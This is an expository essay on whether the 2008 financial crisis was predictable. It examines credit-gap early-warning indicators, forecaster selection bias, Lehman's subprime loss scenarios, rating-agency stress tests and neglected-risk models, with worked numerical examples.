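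One way to guard against hindsight is to fix a rule that uses only the information available at each date, and then count its errors. Borio and Lowe did most of this in 2002, using 38 banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999. On average, each country had roughly one crisis every 27 years, which is close to the 4 percent base rate in the example above.

Their main indicator was the credit gap, which is private credit as a percentage of GDP minus its trend. They calculated each year's trend using only data up to that year. A credit gap above 4 percentage points signaled 79 percent of crises at a one-year horizon and gave false alarms in about 18 percent of non-crisis years. If the chance of a crisis in any given year is 4 percent, such a signal raises it to about 15 percent. Real credit growth above 8 percent in a single year signaled 74 percent of crises but gave false alarms in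 about 35 percent of non-crisis years. The credit gap's better record suggests that risk builds up over several years of fast lending.

Borio and Lowe then required share prices to be 40 percent above trend as well. This cut false alarms to about 5 percent, but it also cut hits to 42 percent. The crises it now missed included several in Southeast Asia in the 1990s and in Latin America around 1980, where the stock market had not been central to the boom. They would have preferred to use property prices, but too few countries had long enough records.

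These results somewhat overstate how well the indicator works. The two economists chose the 4-point threshold after seeing which levels worked best on the same 38 crises. They also counted an alarm as a success if it first sounded in the year of the crisis itself, which might be too late to act. They called the exercise a first step and put little weight on the exact thresholds. An official who wanted to disregard the indicator could also cite earlier research by Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, which had found signs of weakness before many crises but concluded that crises were hard to predict.

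Even so, by the end of 2002 an official could have done most of the calculation in the worked example. The base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate had been published. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2002), a follow-up article by the same economists, reported that banking crises had typically cost countries a double-digit percentage of GDP. The official would still have had to guess how much of that loss a precaution could prevent.

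In March 2009 Claudio Borio and Mathias Drehmann checked how the indicators had done in the crisis then under way. *Assessing the risk of banking crises – revisited* (2009) calls them "fairly successful" in signaling trouble in several banking systems, including that of the United States. By then the indicators included property prices. The 2002 paper had already named property prices as the missing variable, so there is less reason to suspect that they were added just to fit the housing crash.

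### What researchers found after the crisis

In the best-known later study, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) used records from 14 developed countries going back to 1870. They found that fast growth in bank lending over the previous five years made a crisis only slightly more likely. A one-standard-deviation increase in a single year's credit growth raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues got almost the same result from a different sample of 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They acknowledge that crises look largely unpredictable when judged by credit growth alone.

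"Predictable Financial Crises" got better results by looking for credit booms and price booms together. It places a country in the household "red zone" if, over three years, household debt has risen by more than about 7.6 percent of GDP and real house prices by more than about 12.7 percent. A matching zone for businesses uses company debt and share prices, and a looser "yellow zone" has lower cutoffs for both debt and prices. Of the 114 annual observations in the household red zone, 42 (37 percent) preceded a crisis within three years, compared with about 7 percent in normal times.

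The table compares these alarms with the earlier ones. The last two columns are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, using a base rate of 4 percent. The studies define crises and horizons differently, so only large differences between their results are meaningful.

| Alarm | Crises caught | False alarms | d′ | Chance that a crisis begins in a year covered by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
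| Borio and Lowe: credit gap | 79% | 18% | 1.7 | 15% |
| Borio and Lowe: credit gap and share prices | 42% | about 5% | 1.4 | about 25% |
| Greenwood and colleagues: household red zone | 48% | 16% | 1.0 | 11% |
| Greenwood and colleagues: either red zone | 64% | 21% | 1.2 | 11% |
| Greenwood and colleagues: either yellow zone | 82% | 59% | 0.7 | 5% |

Every alarm except the yellow zone clears the 9 percent threshold that applies when missing a crisis is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The yellow zone is weaker than its own row suggests. Moving from the red zones to the yellow ones catches nine more crises but adds 463 years of false alarms. In years that were in a yellow zone but not a red one, the chance of a crisis was 1.9 percent, barely above the 1.7 percent in years with no alarm. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that governments might take mild precautions in the yellow zone, but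 their counts give little support for this outside the red zone.

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that, given simultaneous booms in other countries, the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. The crisis came in 2007, so the alarms of 2002 and 2003 were false by their three-year rule. Someone who took precautions at the first alarm would have borne the cost for several years and faced growing ridicule as house prices kept rising.

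Nobody had these estimates in 2006. The research team chose its variables after the crisis, using a list of crises that other scholars published in 2021. The pattern still holds when the data stop before 2008, and also when the cutoffs for each year come only from earlier data, which reduces the worry that the team merely fitted the past. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, tested the credit gap on 15 countries over almost 150 years. They found that the 2008 crisis did not dominate the results, but that the trend should adjust much faster than earlier researchers had assumed. An official in 2006 could therefore have had roughly the right indicator, but with a trend that adjusted too slowly.

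In a prominent 2009 study, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested whether more than sixty possible causes of the crisis, measured in 2006 or earlier, could explain which of 107 countries suffered most in 2008. Most of the popular explanations, including increases in property and share prices, failed to account for the pattern. Rose and Spiegel concluded that early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will happen, deserved skepticism.

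These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rose and Spiegel compared countries with one another in a single crisis, and in this study they deliberately left out contagion between countries. The other researchers mostly asked when a given country was in more danger than usual. In 2007, Germany was nowhere near either red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. German banks could lose money on other countries' booms, and Germany had a crisis in 2008. An indicator based on German lending and prices would have missed this risk, and in a comparison across countries, Germany would have looked like evidence that booms don't matter.

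Leading American officials have continued to call crises unpredictable. Timothy Geithner, Treasury secretary from 2009, wrote that they cannot be "reliably anticipated or preempted". If "reliably" means knowing the year, the indicators support him, since nearly two-thirds of the household alarms were not followed by a crisis within three years. But a government needs to know only the odds and the costs to justify a precaution.

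The cost estimates are the weakest part of the case for acting. Greenwood and colleagues assume that a crisis costs 150 percent of a year's GDP, in line with earlier studies of permanent losses. In their main illustration, a forceful response, such as a large increase in bank capital requirements, makes a coming crisis 30 percent less severe but costs 1 percent of GDP a year for two years if no crisis was coming. Missing a crisis therefore costs 45 percent of GDP, more than twenty times the 2 percent cost of a false alarm. With these costs, the best alarm would catch about 68 percent of crises, and about 31 percent of its signals would be followed by a crisis within three years.

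But they admit that they have no rigorous estimate of how well such measures work. If the same response reduced the severity of a crisis by only 5 percent, a miss would cost less than four times as much as a false alarm. The threshold would then rise to 21 percent, and an 11 percent chance of crisis would not justify the response. They also observe that economies grew fairly normally after red-zone alarms that proved false, and take this as a hint that false alarms cost little. The evidence is weak, because growth after a harmless boom does not show what restraining it would have cost.

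Because real warnings were hard to tell from false alarms, nobody could name the year of the crisis, and a cautious official might have rejected an expensive remedy. But this difficulty does not explain why so few institutions took cheap precautions, which even a 10 percent chance of disaster would have justified.

### Whether predicting the crisis was a sign of good judgment

Anyone can count a statistical indicator's false alarms, but a person's are harder to count because the public remembers the forecasts that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be evidence of poor judgment. They derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economic forecasters.

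In the survey data, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that this analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation when few others did. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

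Good forecasters discount noisy evidence. As Fang explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. Suppose, for example, that outcomes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees the coming outcome plus an error of the same typical size. The best forecast is then half of what the forecaster sees. When a rare outcome of 2.5 occurs, a careful forecaster will have predicted 2 or more only about 7 percent of the time. One who takes the evidence at face value will have done so 69 percent of the time and will seem to have foreseen the event, even though this person's average squared error across all outcomes is twice as large.

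Judging forecasters only after disasters also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that evaluating forecasts only on extreme events can discredit even the most skillful one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of financial crises, where someone who expects to be evaluated only if a crisis occurs loses nothing by predicting one too often. The mistake of evaluating forecasts this way is still common among professionals. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) finds it in recent comparisons of weather models, some of which include only the forecasts for times when extreme weather occurred.

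This is a good reason to distrust lists of people who "saw 2008 coming". Suppose that five of 100 forecasters predict a crisis every year, and that four of the other 95, who are careful, speak up before a real one. Nine people will have predicted the crisis, but five of them would have said the same in any other year. Those five have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent, so their d′ is 0, and a listener who hears them should still put the chance of a crisis at 4 percent. Readers can't tell which of the twelve people on Bezemer's list belong to which group without a count of their false alarms, including the dollar collapse that several of them expected.

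The finding has limits. The survey forecasts ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and concerned interest rates and inflation, and the outcomes included no financial crisis. Average error is also the wrong score for someone guarding against disaster. If missing a crisis does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a forecaster who is often slightly too pessimistic can be more useful than one who has a smaller average error but never predicts a crisis. Denrell's claim that even two successful bold predictions are probably a fluke also depends on how many people make bold predictions and what they base them on.

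The bias that Denrell and Fang describe comes from choosing forecasters after the event. People who read Baker in 2002 or Shiller in 2005 could not have chosen them for predicting the 2008 crash. These readers had some reason to be wary of anyone who made an extreme forecast, but they did not have to rely on the forecaster's reputation. A bank or central bank with a research department could check the figures itself.

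## The house-price crash that analysts modeled and gave a 5 percent chance

Some analysts at the large investment banks estimated fairly accurately how much subprime mortgages would lose if house prices fell. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published a forecast of losses on a typical pool of new subprime mortgages. They calculated that the pool would lose 17.1 percent of its original value if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. They labeled this scenario "meltdown" and gave it a 5 percent chance. Prices went on to fall slightly faster than that, and pools of this kind lost about as much as the analysts had calculated.

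In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Gerardi, Lehnert and two other Federal Reserve economists used this forecast and others like it to work out whether buyers of subprime securities had misjudged how borrowers would respond to falling prices or how likely prices were to fall.

### Sensitivity to prices and the fall in prices

Write f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The growth of foreclosures is then

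df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The first factor, df/dp, is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices. The second, dp/dt, is the path of prices over time. A forecaster has to get both right because the two are multiplied together.

The sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices also changes with the level of prices. An owner who loses a job can repay the loan by selling the house only if it is worth more than the debt. Foreclosures therefore hardly respond to prices while most owners have substantial equity, but respond sharply once that equity is gone, so data from a boom are a poor guide to foreclosures in a bust.

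The formula does not include careless lending, which many people blamed for the defaults. To test that explanation, Gerardi and colleagues compared about 2 million subprime loans from 1999 to 2004 with 1.5 million from 2005 and 2006. Within a year, 4.6 percent of the earlier loans and 9.3 percent of the later ones had defaulted. They then fitted a model to the earlier loans and applied it to the later ones, using the borrowers' credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the paperwork and other recorded features. The model predicted a default rate of 4.55 percent for the later loans, so their recorded features did not make them look riskier than the earlier ones.

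But the loan data were incomplete. Loans for exactly 80 percent of a house's value defaulted more often than loans for slightly more, yet their interest rates were no higher. Many of these borrowers had probably taken out a second mortgage that investors could not see in the data. Nicholas Souleles, an economist who discussed the paper at a Brookings Institution conference, said the model included few combinations of bad features, such as missing paperwork and a low credit score, so its estimate of the damage from poor lending was a minimum. Another participant, Austan Goolsbee, compared the loans to a budget airline, which is fine until something goes wrong. The comparison fits the formula, because poor lending raises df/dp and does most of its harm when prices fall.

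### What the data available in 2005 could show

To test whether anyone could have measured the sensitivity before the crash, Gerardi and colleagues worked as an analyst could have at the start of 2005, fitting models only to data up to the end of 2004. They then fed in the house prices, interest rates and unemployment that actually followed. Using the actual prices separated the question of sensitivity from the question of forecasting prices.

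They tried this first with the national database of securitized loans that most of the industry used. The model predicted that 9.3 percent of the 2005 loans would default within three years, against 7.9 percent of the 2004 loans. It also predicted that far fewer borrowers would pay off their loans early. Both predictions were in the right direction, but defaults rose much more than the model predicted.

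This database is limited because it follows loans rather than people. If a struggling borrower refinances twice and then defaults on the third loan, it records two successes and one failure, although the household lost its home. The economists therefore turned to Massachusetts property records, which follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. A model fitted to the records for 2000 to 2004 accounted for about 85 percent of later foreclosures among people who bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who bought in 2005.

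The Massachusetts records go back to 1990 and include a regional slump in which prices fell by more than 20 percent. A model estimated on these records did worse than one estimated on a shorter sample without the slump, accounting for a little over half of the foreclosures among the 2004 buyers and only a third among the 2005 buyers. The early 1990s had plenty of underwater owners but few who had bought with subprime loans, so the longer sample made subprime buyers look safer than they were. This result fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that records from a past slump would have given investors much more precise estimates.

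The shorter sample contains almost no underwater owners, so the model had to extend a curve estimated from owners with some equity in their homes to owners with none. Souleles pointed out that the result depends on the shape of the curve, and that nobody in 2005 could have known which shape would work. It seems that an analyst who knew how far prices would fall could have foreseen a large rise in foreclosures, but could also have chosen a defensible model that made the rise look much smaller.

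The banks' own analysts did at least as well. In April 2006 JPMorgan's team found that 20 percent of loans were behind on payments in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans, compared with 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 percent. If the team had extended its estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices, it would have predicted 35 percent of loans behind by May 2008 and 4 percent of the money lost. The actual figures for a comparable set of loans were 39 percent and 4.27 percent.

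### Lehman's five scenarios

The 2008 study concealed the banks' names. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) later identified Lehman and printed the projected loss for each scenario. The third column below is calculated from the second.

| Scenario | House prices | Change after three years | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
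| Aggressive | Up 11% a year | +37% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year | +26% | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | about +16% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 0% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | −14% | 5% | 17.1% |

The last column shows how well Lehman's analysts understood the sensitivity of losses to house prices. Each percentage point less of annual price growth adds 0.6 points to losses between the two best scenarios and 1.2 points between the two worst. In 2008 investors expected pools like this one to lose 17 to 22 percent. By 2012 the forecast was about 22 percent, after house prices had fallen further than the meltdown scenario assumed.

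The probabilities were less impressive. Lehman's analysts put an 80 percent chance on prices rising by 5 percent a year or more, and the probability-weighted average of their scenarios was growth of about 5 percent a year. Even the base scenario assumed that an unusually good period would continue, judging by Shiller's series going back to 1890. The meltdown scenario was no worse than the middle of the range that Dean Baker had forecast in 2002, and none of the scenarios was as severe as the nearly 30 percent fall that eventually came.

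The expected loss on the pool is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability:

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 ≈ 6.0 percent.

If the probability of a meltdown rises to m and the other four probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected loss becomes roughly 5.4 + 11.7m percent. That is 6.6 percent when m is 10 percent, 7.8 percent when it is 20 percent, and 11.3 percent when it is 50 percent. Someone who cared only about the average loss for the whole pool would barely notice if the chance of a meltdown doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

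An investor in a junior tranche was in a very different position. Suppose a tranche pays in full in the first four scenarios and loses everything in a meltdown. Its expected loss equals m, the probability of a meltdown, so doubling m doubles the expected loss. According to Foote and colleagues, a meltdown would have wiped out all but the highest-rated tranches of most subprime deals. Yet of the 4,826 mortgage securities that Standard & Poor's had rated BBB between 1978 and 2004, only 1.2 percent had defaulted by the end of that period. A 5 percent chance of losing everything was about four times that rate. It was also far too high to justify AAA ratings on tranches of a CDO built from BBB securities that would all fail together.

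So Lehman's 5 percent was low as a forecast of house prices, but it was high given how investors used these securities. A buyer who took it seriously would have demanded a much higher return on BBB tranches or avoided them. A regulator might also have acted on it. At a 5 percent probability, a precaution is worthwhile if missing the disaster costs more than nineteen times as much as a false alarm, and the main cost estimates of Greenwood and colleagues put the ratio at more than twenty. The decision would still have been a close call, since a fall in house prices need not cause a banking crisis.

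### Standard & Poor's and the opposite error

A month after Lehman's report, the rating agency Standard & Poor's published its own test. It assumed that over two years prices would fall by 30 percent for half the loans in a pool and by 10 percent for the other half, while the economy slowed without a recession. This was a harsher fall than in Lehman's meltdown scenario. But the agency projected a loss of only 5.8 percent and concluded that no investment-grade tranche would default or be downgraded. Lehman's analysts expected almost the same loss, 5.6 percent, even if prices kept rising by 5 percent a year.

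Analysts at another bank ran Standard & Poor's scenario through their own model and got more than twice the agency's figure. They wrote that the agency's numbers "greatly understate the risk". In May 2006 Standard & Poor's reran the scenario with a mild recession added and still predicted no downgrades of A-rated securities and few of BBB-rated ones.

Deborah Lucas, the paper's other discussant at Brookings, doubted that a rating agency could have been unaware of the link between prices and foreclosures. She thought it more likely that the agency had misjudged how strongly defaults would cluster, and so how far losses would climb from one tranche to the next. Clustering may well explain the missing downgrades, but it can't explain the 5.8 percent figure, because the average loss on a pool is the sum of the expected losses on its loans, whether or not they fail together. Standard & Poor's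 got that figure wrong because it underestimated how sensitive foreclosures were to prices. Its projection of 3.4 percent for the first three years was close to what happened, but it missed the much larger losses that came afterwards.

The rating agency remained optimistic about subprime securities because it thought a crash would do little harm. The bank's analysts thought a crash would do great harm, but they were also optimistic because they considered one very unlikely. By the end of 2005, an investor who combined the analysts' view of borrowers with the agency's willingness to consider a 20 percent fall in house prices could have described the essentials of the mortgage crisis.

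The combination was also rare outside the banks. Bryan Caplan, an economist, recalls in Bet On It's *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* that from 2005 he told friends that prices had reached a plateau, but he never worked out what this implied for mortgage securities. In Lehman's table, three flat years meant a loss of 11.1 percent, enough to hurt the lowest-rated tranches. Caplan is baffled that experts could answer the hard question of how large losses would be at a given level of prices, yet get the easy question of whether prices would keep rising at an unprecedented rate wrong.

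### How slowly belief changed

Most analysts were confident because their records showed no national fall in house prices. In December 2005 one bank's team wrote that such a fall appeared "remote", because annual growth had not been negative since at least 1972. Prices had fallen in some regions, but only during deep local recessions, and few economists expected a recession. An analyst at another bank predicted that prices would "rust but not bust". A third team objected that prices had fallen many times after adjusting for inflation.

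National prices were falling by the autumn of 2006. JPMorgan's analysts followed them in a series of reports called "HPA Update", where HPA stands for home price appreciation. The titles run as follows:

- December 2006: "More widespread declines with early stabilization signs"
- January 2007: "Continuing declines with stronger stabilization signs"
- February 2007: "Tentative stabilization in HPA"
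- March 2007: "Continued stabilization in HPA"
- September 2007: "Near bottom on HPA"
- November 2007: "UGLY! Double digit declines in August and September"

By May 2008 the same team expected prices to drop another 15 percent within a year.

House-price figures arrive about two months late and fluctuate, so an analyst shouldn't abandon a forecast over one bad month. But a reader who accepted Lehman's original probabilities could still have learned a lot from a lasting halt in price growth. In three of Lehman's five scenarios, prices grow by at least 5 percent a year. Once growth has stopped for good, only the pessimistic scenario and the meltdown remain, with original probabilities of 15 and 5 percent. The chance of a meltdown is then 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, and the expected loss on the pool rises from 6.0 to 12.6 percent.

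A reader who thought the pause might be temporary would have changed their view less. Still, JPMorgan's analysts spent most of a year assuming each decline would be the last. Investors were also slow to react, and the ABX index for BBB securities from 2005 stayed flat throughout 2006 even as house prices began to fall.

### Whether optimism about prices was reasonable

Economists who studied housing did not find Caplan's easy question easy. Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists had written during the boom and sorted them into pessimists, optimists and agnostics. The agnostics were the largest group. *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010), their review, concluded that optimism proved wrong but had not been unreasonable beforehand.

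The optimists' best argument concerned the yearly cost of owning a home. In 2005 Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai pointed out that comparing prices with rents, as Baker had done, leaves out much of what an owner pays and gains. They wrote the relationship as

R = P × μ,

where R is a year's rent, P is the price of the house, and μ is the user cost, the yearly cost of owning per dollar of house. User cost includes interest, property tax, maintenance and a premium for risk, minus tax breaks and the expected rise in the price. If μ is 5 percent, a house should sell for 20 times its yearly rent. If interest rates fall and μ drops to 4 percent, the house should sell for 25 times its rent, a rise of a quarter with no bubble involved. The three economists estimated user costs in 46 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2004. In most of them, owning in 2004 was no more expensive relative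 to renting than it had been on average over those 25 years.

This was serious work that answered the simplest version of the pessimists' case. But the formula also implies that prices were vulnerable to small increases in user cost, especially when that cost was low. An increase from 4 to 5 percent, caused by higher interest rates or by buyers expecting slower price growth, cuts the justified price by 20 percent, while an increase from 8 to 9 percent cuts it by 11 percent. Someone could agree with the optimists that houses were fairly priced in 2005 and still regard a 14 percent fall as a real danger.

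The agnostics relied on the general finance principle that large, predictable price falls should not happen. If everyone could see that an asset was overpriced, investors would bet against it and the price would fall at once. The 2010 review *Reasonable People Did Disagree* uses this principle to criticize John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini, two hedge fund investors who made a fortune from the crash. They had noticed that real house prices grew 1.4 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and over 7 percent a year for the next five years, and they concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40 percent to return to trend. The review says this reasoning would have earned a zero in an undergraduate finance exam.

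The principle is weaker for houses than for shares because it depends on investors being able to bet against the asset, and until 2006 there was hardly any practical way to bet against American house prices. The review itself notes that economists had built models in which bubbles last because investors can't correct them. It also shows that some pessimists reasoned badly. In August 2005 Paul Krugman argued that bubbles form on the coasts, where zoning makes it hard to build, but some of the largest price swings came in Las Vegas and Phoenix, which had plenty of land.

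Krugman replied that the evidence "just screamed bubble" and offered a chart of real house prices since the late 1970s. Other critics accused the three economists of excusing their profession, or said that only free-market ideologues had been optimistic. The economists answered on an Atlanta Fed blog. They noted that Mayer's well-known research on the psychology of home sellers suggested he did not think markets were always rational. They responded to the chart by pointing out that real house prices had risen 60 percent between 1942 and 1947 and then stayed high for decades. They denied excusing anyone and argued that economists lack the tools to agree on whether a bubble exists while it is happening, so governments should build a financial system that can survive a steep fall in prices.

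The wartime example is not very persuasive because, as the post acknowledges, that rise made up for a long period of depressed prices, whereas the boom after 1997 started from an ordinary level. The conclusion about policy is much stronger, and it counts against Lehman's probabilities. If reasonable people disagreed, an investor who could not tell who was right should have given some weight to each side. Suppose the investor saw a one in four chance that the pessimists were right, and a 60 percent chance of a meltdown if they were. Even if the chance was otherwise Lehman's 5 percent, the overall chance of a meltdown comes to about 19 percent. The review makes a good case for being unsure where prices were going, but not for being 80 percent sure that they would rise by at least 5 percent a year.

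Gunter Löffler, a German finance economist, asked whether ordinary time-series methods, which project a series from its own past, could have alerted banks to the danger. He found that they gave adequate warning, even though national prices had almost never fallen. These methods can produce outcomes missing from the record because house prices have momentum, so one bad year tends to follow another.

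Suppose that prices grow 5 percent in an average year and that a typical surprise is 4 percentage points. The chance of a total fall of 15 percent over three years is less than 1 in 100,000 if each year's surprise is independent of the last, but about 1 in 100 if four-fifths of each year's deviation from average growth carries over into the next.

Momentum could also mislead, since prices were still rising in 2005. And a risk manager needs only a plausible bad case to prepare for, not a prediction that prices will fall. Löffler's finding therefore counts most against people who thought a national crash impossible. Gerardi and colleagues believe that most analysts thought this of a 20 percent fall, though Lehman's team did include a crash among its scenarios.

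### What could show that 5 percent was wrong

Lucas pointed out at the Brookings conference that we cannot tell from the crash alone what probability analysts should have given it, which most discussions of the crisis overlook. A bank that gave a 5 percent chance to each of twenty unrelated disasters should expect one of them to happen.

The crash is still some evidence against Lehman's 5 percent estimate. If a rival had put the chance at 20 percent, the crash would have been four times as likely under the rival's estimate, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor the rival's by four to one. That is a substantial shift but well short of proof, because the crash could refute only a forecast of zero.

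A longer record could better show whether the forecasts were poorly judged or just unlucky. If Lehman's analysts had given each of twenty independent events a 5 percent chance and four or more had occurred, luck would be a poor explanation, because accurate estimates would produce that result less than 2 percent of the time. The forecasts of five banks about the same housing market don't provide such a record, because they all failed together and so count as little more than one observation.

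Other housing booms provide better evidence for judging the 5 percent estimate. At the conference, the economist Jan Hatzius recalled that most market analysts he had spoken to refused to believe that American house prices could fall nationally, despite large regional falls in the United States and national falls abroad. An analyst in 2005 could have listed those cases and counted how many booms of similar size had ended in a fall of 14 percent or more. This count would test the estimate against what people could have known at the time. Robert Hall, another participant, suggested a similar test using the ratio of prices to rents, which had reached an unprecedented level.

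Lucas also doubted that the published probabilities were sincere. Banks use research reports to help sell securities, and giving a crash a high probability would have discouraged customers from buying. She noted that by 2004 the extra interest on risky corporate debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, even though companies were issuing much more of this debt. She concluded that investors knew the risk and had become unusually willing to take it. The low interest fits her view, but investors might also have accepted it because they sincerely thought defaults were unlikely. Also, a bank that wanted only to reassure its customers would not have needed to publish a loss of 17.1 percent.

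Lehman's analysts included the meltdown scenario in their tables, where a careful reader could see that it would bring defaults and downgrades even among investment-grade securities. They did not discuss these consequences in the text of the report.

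## Why experts leave unlikely outcomes out of account

Lehman's analysts gave a crash in house prices a 5 percent chance. Many others in the market would have agreed, if asked, that prices can fall, but they may never have considered a crash when they priced a security. A neglected risk is a possibility that people know about but don't consider, and it affects markets differently from a risk they have judged to be small.

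Two investors are offered a bond that pays $100, or nothing if there is a crash. The first puts the chance of a crash at 5 percent and will pay at most $95. If bad news doubles that chance, the bond loses about 5 percent of its value. The second has not considered a crash, so pays $100 and treats the bond as a substitute for government debt. Once this investor thinks of a crash, the bond no longer suits that purpose, and even a 10 percent chance of losing everything may be reason enough to sell at a very low price.

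### A model with three states of the economy

*Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) models a market in which everyone makes this mistake. In the model, the economy can grow, slip into a downturn or fall into a recession. The numbers in the example below are illustrative but satisfy the model's assumptions.

A pool of mortgages will pay $120 if the economy grows (an 89 percent chance), $80 in a downturn (6 percent) and $50 in a recession (5 percent). Investors want only safe payments, so they count only the least a security could pay in any outcome they consider. Because safe assets are scarce, investors will pay $1.10 for each dollar they are sure to receive later. The banks that own the mortgages do not mind risk and value an expected dollar at $1.

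Banks can therefore gain 10 cents on every dollar of safe claims they create from the mortgages. They sell claims that promise $1 each and keep whatever is left over. If everybody considers all three states, the banks sell 50 claims, which are safe because the mortgages always pay at least $50.

If people think only about the two most likely states, which Gennaioli and colleagues call "local thinking", the worst outcome they consider is a downturn. The banks therefore issue 80 claims, and both they and the investors believe all 80 are safe. In a recession, the claims would share $50, so each would pay 62.5 cents.

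Then mildly bad news arrives, such as a rise in late payments. Suppose such news appears 50 percent of the time before growth, 60 percent of the time before a downturn and 80 percent of the time before a recession. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a recession rises from 5 to about 8 percent, and the chance of a downturn from 6 to about 7 percent. The changes are small, but a recession is now the second most likely state, so investors now consider it instead of the downturn. They realize that a claim might pay only 62.5 cents, and they value it at 1.10 × 62.5, or about 69 cents.

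| | People consider all three states | People consider the two likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Claims issued | 50 | 80 |
| Gain the banks expect from issuing them | $5 | $8 |
| Price of a claim before the news | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Payment per claim in a recession | $1.00 | $0.625 |
| Price after the news, if banks have no cash | $1.10 | $0.69 |

The banks expect each claim to pay about 97 cents on average, so with enough cash they would buy the claims back and hold the price at that level. Otherwise the price falls to 69 cents, because the claims stay with people who cannot tolerate any risk.

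The investors in this example bought the claims with their own money, so no lender is forcing them to sell. The price falls because the claims are no longer safe, which was the only reason investors wanted them, and because the banks issued 30 more of them than the mortgages could support in a recession. Borrowing would make the fall worse, since lenders accept a supposedly safe security as collateral for almost its full value.

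In another version of the model, banks lack cash because they must put some of their own money into new mortgages before they can sell claims on them. They commit all of it, since each dollar lets them sell more claims. Under some conditions, bankers who foresee the recession also commit all their money, because they keep the profits if the economy grows. The model therefore works even if only the customers overlook the recession.

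The most extreme assumption in the model by Gennaioli and colleagues is that investors refuse all risk. They report similar but weaker results when investors tolerate some risk, and many real institutions had rules or habits that restricted them to securities with the highest ratings. The timing of the panic also fits the model. The riskier mortgage tranches had been losing value for months, but funding markets seized up only in the summer of 2007, when investors learned that AAA securities could lose money.

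The same thing had happened before with a different risk. In the 1980s investment banks created mortgage bonds that would hold their value as long as homeowners paid off their loans early at about the usual rate. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in the early 1990s, more homeowners refinanced than ever before. Even the best-protected of these bonds fell steeply in value, and investors went back to government debt.

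### When bad news starts to count

In that model, people overlook a recession because it is the least likely state. But financial crises are not especially rare, and people seem to overlook them most during booms, when crises are more likely than usual. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, tried to explain this with representativeness, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people tend to judge how likely something is by how well it matches the evidence in front of them. A run of rising house prices looks like part of a lasting boom, so people expect one.

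The 2015 model measures how representative an outcome is by how much the latest news has changed its probability:

R = (probability after the news) / (probability before the news).

People then multiply the odds of the less representative outcome by δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, they are fully rational, and if it is 0, they forget that outcome entirely.

Suppose investors start with a 20 percent chance of large losses on a mortgage and δ is 0.2. In the model, the starting belief counts as one observation, so after three pieces of good news a rational investor would put the chance at 0.2/4, or 5 percent. Investors in the model put it at only about 1 percent, because the good news has made large losses less representative.

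If one piece of bad news now arrives along with 20 pieces of good news, the rational estimate barely moves, from 5 to 4.8 percent, and investors in the model still estimate 1 percent. If it arrives with only 10 pieces of good news, the rational estimate rises to 8 percent. But losses have become the representative outcome, so the same habit that made investors underestimate the risk makes them overestimate it, and their estimate jumps from 1 to 30 percent.

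Gennaioli and colleagues use this result to explain why investors stayed calm when Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 and panicked only after Lehman failed. Their formula fits that history less well than their description does. In the example, beliefs flip once there is more than one bad piece of news for every 19 good ones, and 1 to 19 is also the rational odds of large losses before the news. Investors in the model therefore ignore bad news only when there is less of it than a rational observer would have expected. That is hard to reconcile with falling house prices, bankrupt lenders and the collapse of a major investment bank. The formula fits even less well after a longer boom, because the rational odds of losses are lower and even less bad news is enough to change investors' minds.

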